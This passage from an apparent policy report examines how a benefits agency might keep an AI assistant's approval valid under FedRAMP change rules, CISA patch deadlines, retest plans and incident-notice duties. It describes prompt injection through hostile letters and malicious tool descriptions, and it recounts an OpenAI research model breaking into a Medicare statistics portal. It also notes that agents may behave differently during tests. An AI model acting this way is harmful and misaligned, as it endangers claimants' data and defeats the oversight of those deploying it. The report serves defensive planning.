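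The existing FedRAMP authorisation covered the service around the model. FedRAMP finished that review before GPT-5.6 came out, since the newest model on offer when OpenAI announced the authorisation was GPT-5.5. FedRAMP's indicators do not cover a model's behaviour, so the authorisation was not evidence of how either model would handle a hostile letter. OpenAI said that agencies would no longer have to choose between "cutting-edge AI and trusted deployment environments". The environment may be trustworthy, but a model running in it can still behave in unsafe ways.

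The attack has limited bearing on whether a government should use GPT-5.6 to draft letters, because a chatbot with no tools cannot attack a network by itself. It matters much more for an agent with access to an agency's systems, because an attacker who hijacks the agent also gains the model's skill at breaking into other systems. Before approving that use, an official should find out what tools and permissions the model had during the attack, which safeguards were switched on, and what OpenAI changed afterwards.

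OpenAI then agreed terms that widened government access to Daybreak Blue, a model for cyber defenders. From 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, every verified government entity is approved to buy it at half the standard price. An agency's own official still has to decide whether to adopt it.

### The cost of refusing

Refusal also has drawbacks, and M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to consider the effects of not using AI. Gray Barrett, who leads AI training for State Department staff, estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, as Will reported. If the benefits office had 500 caseworkers and achieved the same saving, it would gain 1,000 hours a week, equivalent to 25 full-time posts. For each month of delay, the office would lose about 4,300 hours of staff time it could have saved, and claimants would wait longer for decisions.

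That estimate comes from an official whose job is to promote the technology, and the saving may not apply to case files. A caseworker who spends five minutes checking the original behind each of 24 summaries a week would lose the two hours saved. The pilot should therefore measure the time from opening a file to making a sound decision, including the checking.

Staff may also turn to unapproved tools. The office can estimate how many already do by counting visits to public chatbots in its network logs. It should compare the risk of this use with the risk of the assistant. If dozens of caseworkers are pasting letters into personal accounts, a read-only assistant with a good contract could improve security even though hostile letters sometimes mislead it. This argument gives little support to an agent that changes records, since caseworkers cannot give a personal chatbot that power.

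## Keeping the assurance valid after adoption

Suppose the benefits office approves its read-only case-file assistant in January 2027. The approval is based on tests of one model version, with one system prompt, one set of tools and one group of users. A week later, the supplier or the office's own staff could change any of these, and the signed approval would not show the change.

### How an approval goes out of date

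The supplier will probably make the most changes. A new model may write better summaries but be easier to manipulate. A small edit to the system prompt, such as telling the assistant to be more helpful with requests it finds in letters, may also make it more likely to follow hidden instructions. A new feature, such as web search, would create another way for case-file text to leave the office and another place for attackers to leave instructions.

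An administrator in the office might connect another folder or widen the account's permissions, and no supplier will warn the office about either change. Staff can also start using the product in ways the approval doesn't cover, even if the product stays the same. If the office approved the assistant only for summaries but caseworkers start asking it whether a claim should succeed, it may become high-impact AI under M-25-21.

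Attackers can make an approval out of date even if the product and its use stay the same. The office accepted the assistant because none of the 300 hostile letters in its test changed an important fact. If someone publishes a better attack technique in March, the test result will still be accurate, but the claim it supported may no longer be true.

### FedRAMP's change rules

FedRAMP used to require 30 days' notice before any significant change to a cloud service, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A significant change is one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's new rules, in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), divide these changes into three types and require advance notice for only one.

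| Type | What it covers | Notice to agencies | FedRAMP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Changes that recur as part of normal operations or the repair of flaws | None | Routine patches, new firewall rules, and normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle |
| Adaptive | Changes that do not recur routinely and bring no substantive risk that needs in-depth assessment | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
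| Transformative | Changes with substantive potential risks that are likely to affect existing risk decisions | At least 30 business days before starting, at least 10 business days before starting, within 5 business days after finishing, and within 5 business days after completing verification | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, such as by using a new outside service or training on the data |

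If a change would move the service to another certification class, the supplier needs a new assessment.

The supplier decides the type of each change. Each notice must explain that choice, give the reason for the change and its effect on customers, and include the impact analysis and the approver's name. The supplier must also record how it classified changes, but it has to show these records only to FedRAMP, on request. An agency may therefore never learn that the supplier classified a change as routine.

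FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that an outside assessor review a transformative change in advance when the security decisions need human judgement. In an emergency, the supplier may make any change at once and send the notices afterwards.

The rules cover certificates in Classes B, C and D, so an office running a pilot on a Class A service should ask for notice in its contract. The rules have applied to new 20x certificates since 4 July 2026 and apply to existing certificates from 1 January 2027. Suppliers with existing 20x certificates have a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after that date. The grace period for Rev5 ends on 1 June 2027.

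### What the office would learn, and when

Suppose the supplier makes a change on Monday 12 April 2027. It might adjust a filter as part of its regular updates, add a new model on the same servers, or start a week of work to connect another company's web search. The dates below are the latest that the rules allow, and no federal holiday falls in the period.

| Date | Routine: adjusted filter | Adaptive: new model | Transformative: outside web search |
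|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | | | Notice of initial plans |
| 29 March | | | Notice of final plans |
| 12 April | Change made | Change made | Work starts |
| 16 April | | | Work finishes |
| 23 April | | | Notice that work has finished |
| 26 April | | Notice of the change | |
| 30 April | | | Supplier completes verification |
| 7 May | | | Notice of the results |
| 28 May | | | Updated user documentation |
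| **Chance to object** | None, unless the office notices the change itself | Only after the change | Six weeks before the change, but no veto |

The office could be two weeks behind in testing the new model. If the office handles 3,000 letters a week, the assistant could summarise 6,000 letters with a model that nobody there has tested. Under GSA's contract clause, the office might learn of the change a week earlier, but only if the supplier judges that the new model is materially worse.

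The rules give agencies no power to block any type of change. FedRAMP can require a supplier to wait longer or get advance approval, as a condition of a formal corrective action plan or another agreement. An agency that objects can stop sending sensitive files, suspend use under the GSA clause, withdraw its own authorisation or ask the supplier to leave the feature switched off. These steps are more useful on 1 March than on 26 April. But even six weeks' notice does not let the office test the new version, because the supplier does not have to provide early access.

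FedRAMP's AI examples leave room for disagreement because they cover adding a model but not retraining or replacing the current one. A supplier could call a replacement an adaptive change by analogy, or a routine one if the supplier updates the model every month. Adding an email tool would probably be a transformative change if the supplier built it into the service, because claimants' information could then reach new places. But if the office connected its own mailbox through an existing feature, the supplier might have nothing to report.

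The distinction between the two AI examples makes sense for judging where data goes, since a new model on the same servers need not send a file to anyone new. It does not help with the office's fourth claim, because the new model may be more vulnerable to a hostile letter than the old one.

### Notice or prior approval

The best argument for requiring suppliers to notify agencies of changes, rather than get their approval, is that suppliers can make repairs sooner. Suppose the supplier finds that attackers can get past a filter by writing their instructions in a rare alphabet. If agencies took six weeks to approve the repair, attackers who knew the trick could use it throughout that time. An emergency exception would help, but staff would spend time arguing over which repairs were urgent.

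Approval is also hard to organise when hundreds of customers share a service. If any agency could block an update, the supplier would have to wait for the slowest agency or maintain several versions, each with its own flaws. Many agencies also lack the people to examine each change, so their approval could become a formality.

The agency, however, has to answer to claimants for the result. It accepted the risk of a particular product, and a supplier that wants to launch a new model has a commercial reason to judge the change minor. An adaptive change is defined as one that brings no risk needing in-depth assessment, and nobody can be confident that a new model meets that definition before testing it in the customer's setting.

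A supplier can reasonably notify the office of a patch after installing it, but this approach is poorly suited to new models. A contract can let the supplier repair ordinary software immediately but require it to keep the old model available for 30 days while the office tests the new one. Running two models for a month would cost the supplier money, but the request is realistic because developers commonly keep older versions available for a while anyway.

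### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

Assistants also run on ordinary software, and attackers can exploit a known flaw there within days or even hours of a patch. In June 2026 CISA set deadlines for federal civilian agencies in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each repair on four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
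- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a standard public identifier, so the agency mainly has to know which of its systems are exposed. Depending on the answers, it has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or can wait for the next major upgrade, according to *CISA BOD 26-04*, a guide from the security company Action1. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that these are calendar days, so an agency that learns of the most urgent kind of flaw on a Friday has to fix it over the weekend.

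In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's recommended schedule for this check, which starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Within 2 hours, the agency identifies the affected systems. By hour 24, it has saved the evidence, applied critical patches and begun to contain any intrusion. It analyses the evidence by hour 48 and reports by hour 72. The agency saves the evidence first because switching off a computer erases whatever was in its memory, including traces of the attacker.

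Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December. The directive binds contractors only through their contracts, but it requires agencies to check whether those contracts need changes.

FedRAMP changed its rules for cloud services to match the directive. It had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028, but moved the date to 7 December 2026. A supplier that is not ready can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which includes notifying all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certificate. The benefits office should therefore find out well before March whether its supplier has such a plan.

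The old process relied on monthly scans, which FedRAMP called insufficient. Under the new rules, suppliers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. They must repair flaws in CISA's catalogue by the directive's deadlines unless they have valid technical reasons not to. They may also reduce the danger without fully repairing a flaw, for instance by making it unreachable from the internet.

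In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley doubts that the shortest deadline is practical and calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Wiley also points out that the directive does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them, or flaws with no patch. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, by contrast, argues in SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government. FedRAMP expects suppliers to deal with serious internet-facing flaws within two to four days.

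Recent attacks support Waterman on the need to act quickly. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA warned on 30 November 2026 about programs that use AI agents to carry out intrusions. According to CISA, these programs use familiar techniques against known flaws, but they let attackers try more routes into more organisations in the same time. Patches for these flaws therefore still work if the agency installs them before an attack.

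None of these deadlines does much for the office's fourth claim, because no patch removes a language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions.

### When a patch causes an outage

Hurried patches can also break systems, and a three-day deadline leaves little time to test them. The benefits office can weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of an attack for each system. If the assistant saves 1,000 staff hours a week, losing it for a working day adds about 200 hours of staff work, and caseworkers can read the letters themselves in the meantime. The theft of thousands of medical reports can't be undone, so the office should patch the assistant quickly, even at some risk of an outage.

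An outage in the system that pays benefits, however, could leave people without money for food. Its engineers should first install the patch on a copy, check that payments still work, and have a tested way to restore the old version. They can gain time by taking the vulnerable part off the internet, since the directive's deadline can change once the public can no longer reach that part. CISA also asks agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty installing a particular patch.

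### Quarterly reports and the agency's own monitoring

Suppliers must now send a quarterly report to keep their FedRAMP certificates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the report includes transformative changes, reported incidents or a statement that there were none, lessons from those incidents, and updated advice on using the service securely.

The list of accepted vulnerabilities, which are flaws the supplier has decided to tolerate, may be the most useful part for the benefits office. FedRAMP has abolished the older plans in which suppliers set dates for repairs, because suppliers mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods. With the new list, suppliers disclose the flaws they accept more openly, but an agency still has to decide whether it can accept them too.

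Under Circular A-130, agencies still have to monitor their own use of a service. The supplier's report cannot show that caseworkers have stopped opening the original letters, or that an administrator has given the assistant access to another folder. A manager could find out by reviewing a sample of the office's logs each month.

### A retest plan

The office can retest the software with the test files and pass conditions it wrote before adoption. It should first pin the model version if the supplier allows it, which means using a named version that the developer will not change instead of the newest one. Pinning lets the office choose when to switch models, but the supplier can still change its filters or system prompt, and a pinned model does not improve as attackers find new techniques. The developer will eventually retire the pinned version, so the contract should state how much notice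 the office will get.

The plan also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that the office repeats to find out whether something has become worse. For the assistant, it would contain:

- ordinary case files with known facts that a good summary must include
- the hostile letters from the original test
- attempts to open a forbidden file, change a record and send a message
- a check that the logs recorded all of this.

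The office should keep the set private so that the supplier cannot train the model on it. When a hostile letter succeeds, the office can give it to the supplier and write a new one to replace it in the set.

A fixed test set cannot show whether attackers have improved, so a tester should also spend a few days each quarter trying newly published attack techniques and adapting them to the assistant. The tester should add any that succeed to the regression set.

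Since routine changes come without notice, the office could also run 20 of the tests every Monday. Twenty tests will miss small changes, but a sudden run of failures would be a good reason to call the supplier.

Some events should prompt a test before the next quarter. The responses below are illustrative.

| Trigger | What the office does | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Runs the full regression set and tries fresh attacks | Old version if pinned. Otherwise, no decisions against claimants without a second reader |
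| New tool, data source or permission | Rewrites the claims and tests those affected | Without the addition |
| New attack on the same model or a similar product | Tries it within two working days | Continues unless the attack succeeds |
| Staff use the assistant for a new task | Decides whether to test and approve that task | Approved tasks only |
| Serious incident or near miss | Saves the logs, investigates and retests after the repair | Switched off |

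The plan should also state when the official will withdraw approval. Reasons might include the software failing an essential claim when no limit on its use would make up for the failure, losing its FedRAMP certificate, or missing a scheduled retest. If approval continued by default after a missed retest, it would no longer be based on current evidence.

To withdraw the assistant, the office should disable its account in the file store. The office controls that account, so this works even if the supplier is slow to respond and staff ignore an email telling them to stop. The office should then save the logs, ask the supplier to delete the case-file text it holds, and return caseworkers to the old procedure. It should practise these steps once a year so that caseworkers remember how to do the job without the assistant.

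A small agency may struggle to run the whole plan. Agencies that buy the same product could share a regression set for the model, but each would still have to test its own permissions and data connections.

### Incident notice

The supplier may discover an intrusion before the office does. FedRAMP used to require a report within one hour for every security incident. Under the 2026 rules, the deadline depends on the incident's severity and the service's class. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it ranges from 15 minutes for a serious incident in Class D to one business day for a minimal one in Class A or B. The supplier then sends FedRAMP and every affected agency updates and, after recovery, a final report.

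These deadlines apply when an incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A leaked case file clearly qualifies, but a false summary may not, because the original letter is undamaged. The office's contract should say that a successful prompt injection counts as an incident even if no data leaves the service.

The office must also report incidents. Federal law requires civilian agencies to notify CISA of incidents involving their information, even when a contractor manages the system, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.

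An agent can also cause an incident without an intruder. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for such cases. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures, and a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

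Before any incident, organisations should restrict network access, run drills, set up severity scores and have a quick way to stop the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Organisations should also give outsiders a way to report harm. After an incident, they should save the evidence, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, and notify affected parties and the government. Johnson reported that, under the guidance, executives should also take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and organisations should not rely only on other AI systems to watch an agent.

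The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such AI to adopt the practices.

If a future email agent at the benefits office sends a claimant's medical report to a stranger without being instructed to, that could be a control incident. If it does so because of a hidden instruction in a letter, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but the harm to the claimant is the same, so the office's reporting rule should cover both cases.

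#### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how long notice of an incident can take when no contract requires it. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model had found a way, without a password, to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that it reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and the prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

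Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) brings together the dates from OpenAI's account and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and testing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
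| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

The government therefore received notice 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its model had done, then nearly four more to send the email. A strict reporting deadline that started at discovery would have removed most of those last four weeks, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first eight.

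OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. FedRAMP's separate initial and final reports are meant to avoid this kind of delay by letting the supplier give a warning before its investigation is complete. But those rules protect a service's federal customers, and Services Australia was an outsider whose server the model had attacked. An agency can be in that position without having bought any AI.

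The agency also lost time. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and five days passed between OpenAI's email and the report to the country's cybersecurity agency. The benefits office could avoid this by publishing a security contact that reaches its duty security team directly and sending it a test report from outside every few months. It should also set up an alert for unexpected commands on its public servers, so it does not have to wait for an email from the company whose model sent them.

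## Why written guidance falls behind the technology

If the benefits office's supplier switches to a new model in April, the office can rerun its tests that week, but the published guidance that some of its requirements are based on may stay the same for years.

### How long the documents take

NIST's project page for its AI overlays, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The page listed no later draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, so the office was still waiting for an outline of the overlay for assistants.

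NIST's Cyber AI Profile has also moved slowly. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. NIST held three working sessions in April and May and is still reviewing comments.

AI models improved quickly over the same period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI evaluation group METR, reported that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time.

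The table sets this rate against NIST's dates and those in FedRAMP's change log. The last column assumes that the rate held throughout.

| Interval | Dates | Length | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays, from concept paper to first outline | 14 August 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 5 months | 2.5 times |
| Overlays, from concept paper to latest page update, with no full draft | 14 August 2025 to 20 October 2026 | 14 months | 15 times |
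| Cyber AI Profile, from preliminary draft to the "super intelligence" order, with no later draft | 16 December 2025 to 29 September 2026 | 9 months | 6 times |
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules, from the year's first consultations to release | 13 January to 24 June 2026 | 5 months | 3 times |

FedRAMP had a head start, because it had first consulted on some of these rules, including those on change notices, in April 2025.

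Time horizons measure the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can handle. They don't measure security risk, so a model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous or as easy to deceive. The trend towards longer tasks still matters to people who write guidance because it affects what organisations ask agents to do. Advice for an assistant that works for a few minutes under supervision may not suit an agent that works unattended all night.

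Tenfold growth in AI time horizons can be misleading even as a measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

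The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas one plausible kind of error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

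### The 2023 guidelines and the 2026 agent guidance

The Guidelines for secure AI system development came out in November 2023, and the joint guidance on agents followed 29 months later. NCSC and CISA helped write both, so comparing them shows how these agencies changed their advice.

| Subject | Advice in 2023 | Advice in 2026 | How the 2023 advice has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | Confirm that AI suits the task | Consider other solutions, including dropping the task | Still holds |
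| Tampering | Publish fingerprints or signatures of model files | Make agents prove that they are running unmodified code | Still holds |
| Permissions | Apply "appropriate restrictions" to actions, and control what data the system can reach | Give each agent the minimum access, and check it at every request | Holds, but too vague for agents |
| Monitoring | Log inputs and measure outputs | Also record tool calls, memory and changes of privilege | Not enough for agents |
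| Testing | Benchmark and red-team before release | Keep testing, because agents may behave differently during a test | Holds, but proves less than it seemed to |
| Updates | Automatic by default | Allow only approved versions of tools, and keep a way to restore earlier behaviour | Wrong for an agent's tools if followed literally |
| Several agents working together | Nothing specific | Separate identities, unified logs and limits on what agents can delegate | Missing |

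Little of the 2023 advice has become plainly wrong, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still list the Guidelines as a resource. The advice on updates is the most outdated. NCSC and CISA told providers to include automated updates by default in every product. That is still right for most security patches, but if an agent's tools update automatically, new code can run with the agent's permissions before anyone has examined it.

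NCSC and CISA partly anticipated this problem. They advised providers to treat major updates like new versions and to help customers evaluate model changes, for example by giving them preview access. This advice is more useful to the benefits office than FedRAMP's newer change rules, which do not require preview access.

The advice on monitoring has become incomplete. The office can learn a lot about an assistant that only summarises by comparing each letter with its summary. An agent, however, might read six files, call a tool and store a false note in its memory before producing a harmless-looking reply. The 2026 guidance therefore recommends monitoring internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, but the resulting logs are so long and repetitive that reviewers may struggle to find anything useful in them.

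The Guidelines devoted only one bullet point to AI that takes actions, which was understandable when few organisations used agents. They did not cover attacks aimed at an agent's choice of tools. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a genuine one, or give it a persuasive description, which makes agents more likely to choose it. If the office let an agent find its own tool for checking addresses, a persuasive description could be enough for an attacker to hijack the agent.

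The guidance also assigns responsibility differently now. In 2023, NCSC and CISA put most of it on providers because users could see so little of the systems. The 2026 guidance has separate advice for developers, sellers and operators of agents. This is sensible, because an operator that gives an agent a payment account creates a risk that the model's developer cannot remove.

### Whether general advice lasts longer

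SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the Guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. The criticism was fair, but it also helps explain why so much of the text is still usable, since advice like "apply appropriate restrictions" doesn't need revising when a new kind of agent appears.

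Advice to take "appropriate" measures is hard to check because a supplier and an assessor could disagree about what is appropriate. By contrast, the 2026 guidance tells organisations to prevent an agent from writing to its logs or changing its own privileges, and an engineer could test in an afternoon whether it can do either.

Some specific advice has also lasted. The recommendation to publish fingerprints of model files is precise and testable, and it is as useful now as in 2023. The list of open-source testing tools has gone out of date much faster, because most of the tools test classifiers or text models rather than agents. The reading list includes a draft of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, while NIST's overlay project now uses a 2025 edition of that taxonomy.

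General advice lasted longer on the whole, but what it was about mattered at least as much as how general it was. Advice about files, permissions and logs can be precise and still last, because those parts of a system work much as they did before. Precise advice about how models behave, or which tools to test them with, goes out of date quickly. Two documents are limited evidence for a rule, but the pattern fits Lai and Spring's argument that AI is a type of software. An office using an old document can reasonably keep the advice about ordinary software and look for newer sources on the model.

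### Consultation and international agreement

Twenty-three cybersecurity bodies co-signed the Guidelines, and 17 companies, universities and research organisations also contributed to them. Broad agreement gives a document authority and spares suppliers from conflicting national demands. It also makes revision harder, because an agency that wants to change a paragraph has to consult its partners or accept that its version will differ from theirs.

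Published versions of the agent guidance already differ slightly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security dates its web version to 21 July, more than two months after CISA announced the guidance, and last changed it on 10 September. The Canadian text advises organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", while the Australian text uses the phrase "with security in mind". This difference is harmless, but readers have to compare the two versions to know that.

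The 45-day public comment period for the Cyber AI Profile accounts for only a small part of the time since the preliminary draft. NIST then had to read the comments, hold the working sessions and revise the text. Its web page for the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) dates from August, more than six months after the workshop. One workshop theme was the Profile's stability over time, which suggests that participants also worried about how often it would change.

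Some delays have nothing to do with AI. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, FedRAMP paused its community working groups and repeatedly extended its consultations. The shutdown also fell between NIST's overlay concept paper and its first outline, although NIST does not attribute the gap to it.

### Company information and weak evidence

Agencies often have to learn about new models from the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the 2023 Guidelines. These companies had knowledge that the agencies needed, but also an interest in rules that suited their own products.

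An outside evaluator with privileged access may still be unable to publish what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An official who bases public guidance on such a report has to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

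Government cybersecurity staff do not always have access to the most capable AI models. In June 2026, officials were considering whether CISA should use Anthropic's Mythos to scan federal networks for unknown flaws (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). Without access to such models, an agency has to write about them largely from other people's accounts.

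The hardest problem is that researchers do not yet know which defences work, and better access would not solve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that tests of agents only partly reproduce real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. They conclude that these limits make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They also note that existing lists of attacks focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

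Weak evidence is probably the most important reason advice about models lags. FedRAMP wrote a large set of rules in a few months with about two dozen employees, but those rules mostly cover hosting, where engineers already know good practice. NIST has no proven control against prompt injection to put in an overlay for assistants, however soon it publishes one. Weak evidence does not excuse all the delay, since NIST could already have published the parts on permissions and logging.

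### CISA's capacity

CISA lost staff in the year before June 2026. That June, it was preparing to expand hiring after the reductions and a restructuring (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). In October, CISA published a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities. The agency was still rebuilding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

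CISA also lacked a permanent director. The president's nominee, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about budget, staffing and priorities at a confirmation hearing, Geller (2026) reported on 19 November in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. At about the same time, the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Sean Cairncross as White House cyber director, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, pointed out that these changes came as AI-powered threats were growing.

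CISA was also missing from the White House's new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", when President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. The task force is meant to address AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive. Its official purpose is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators. That overlaps heavily with CISA's work, yet the agency was "nowhere to be seen", according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that public discussions of the task force still left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

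CISA may still contribute privately. It also kept publishing, with guidance on agents in May, advice for AI developers in October and a warning about AI-driven attacks in November. No public evidence links the staff cuts to a delay in any particular document. But an agency short of experts is likely to put new threats ahead of reviewing old guidance, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it has skipped a revision.

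NIST has faced similar doubts. In 2025, CIO Dive reported concern about its capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff.

### New names and changed remits

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI on 3 June 2025. Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In the Commerce Department's official explanation, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick argued that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", be industry's main contact in government for testing, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

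The next renaming, to CAISSI, changed little besides the name. NIST now lists the same six duties for the centre in almost the same words, with "SI" replacing "AI". They still include writing guidelines on the security of these systems, which is the duty that matters most to an agency buying an assistant.

NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group that helps develop guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and would help it carry out the president's AI action plan. The consortium's six task groups work on measurement and evaluation, which may still be useful for security.

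Political change does more damage when it removes the basis for a document, as President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did for much of CISA's AI roadmap. A new government is entitled to set new priorities, but an agency that expects another reversal has less reason to start a three-year project.

### Ways of keeping guidance current

Agencies can leave a general document unchanged and publish short technical supplements to it. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is one such supplement to the UK Code. The government commissioned the guide from an outside security architect, and officials reviewed each version. Australia took a similar approach when it published advice on using AI agents for cyber defence. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, that advice refers readers to the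 joint guidance for more detail.

One country can issue a supplement without reopening a text that 23 organisations endorsed. But readers then have to find every supplement and work out which one applies when two disagree. An agency could reduce this problem by listing all current supplements at the top of the main document and withdrawing old ones.

Overlays let NIST adapt controls that federal agencies already know and must use, so it doesn't have to invent a new system of access control for AI, and agencies can reuse their existing records. But having a stable catalogue of controls doesn't make the AI-specific part any quicker to write. NIST could release overlays in pieces, starting with permissions, logs and accounts, and leave model defences for later. Agencies would get usable advice sooner, though some might mistake an unfinished overlay for a complete one.

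FedRAMP publishes machine-readable templates and a public change log alongside its rules. Suppliers can check the format of their evidence with a program, and agencies can subscribe to the log instead of comparing old and new pages. The log lists minor revisions to the 2026 rules on 25 June, 14 July and 13 September, mostly corrections and clarifications.

Keeping up with the log takes time. FedRAMP opened 18 consultations and issued 19 public notices between January and mid-November 2026, which is a lot for a small agency to follow. Correctly formatted content can also be false or irrelevant, and the log did not record that FedRAMP's priority scheme for AI had quietly ended.

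When the Guidelines came out, Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that NCSC and CISA would review them regularly. In April 2026, the copy from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) still showed 27 November 2023 as both its publication date and its last update. The agencies may have reviewed the text and found nothing to change, but a reader cannot tell. The agencies could print the date of the last review and the name of the body responsible, even when the text stays the same. An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on them to review it, but if they missed the date, organisations would have no official advice.

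Sharing attack data could strengthen the weak evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sharing evaluation results and building common lists of threats. If the benefits office finds a letter that deceives its assistant, other agencies could test theirs with it the same day, long before anyone updates a guidance document. But attackers could use a shared collection of attacks if it leaked, and developers could train their models to resist those attacks without making them more secure in general. Restricting access and adding new attacks each month would reduce both problems, but someone would have to run the collection and decide who can use it.

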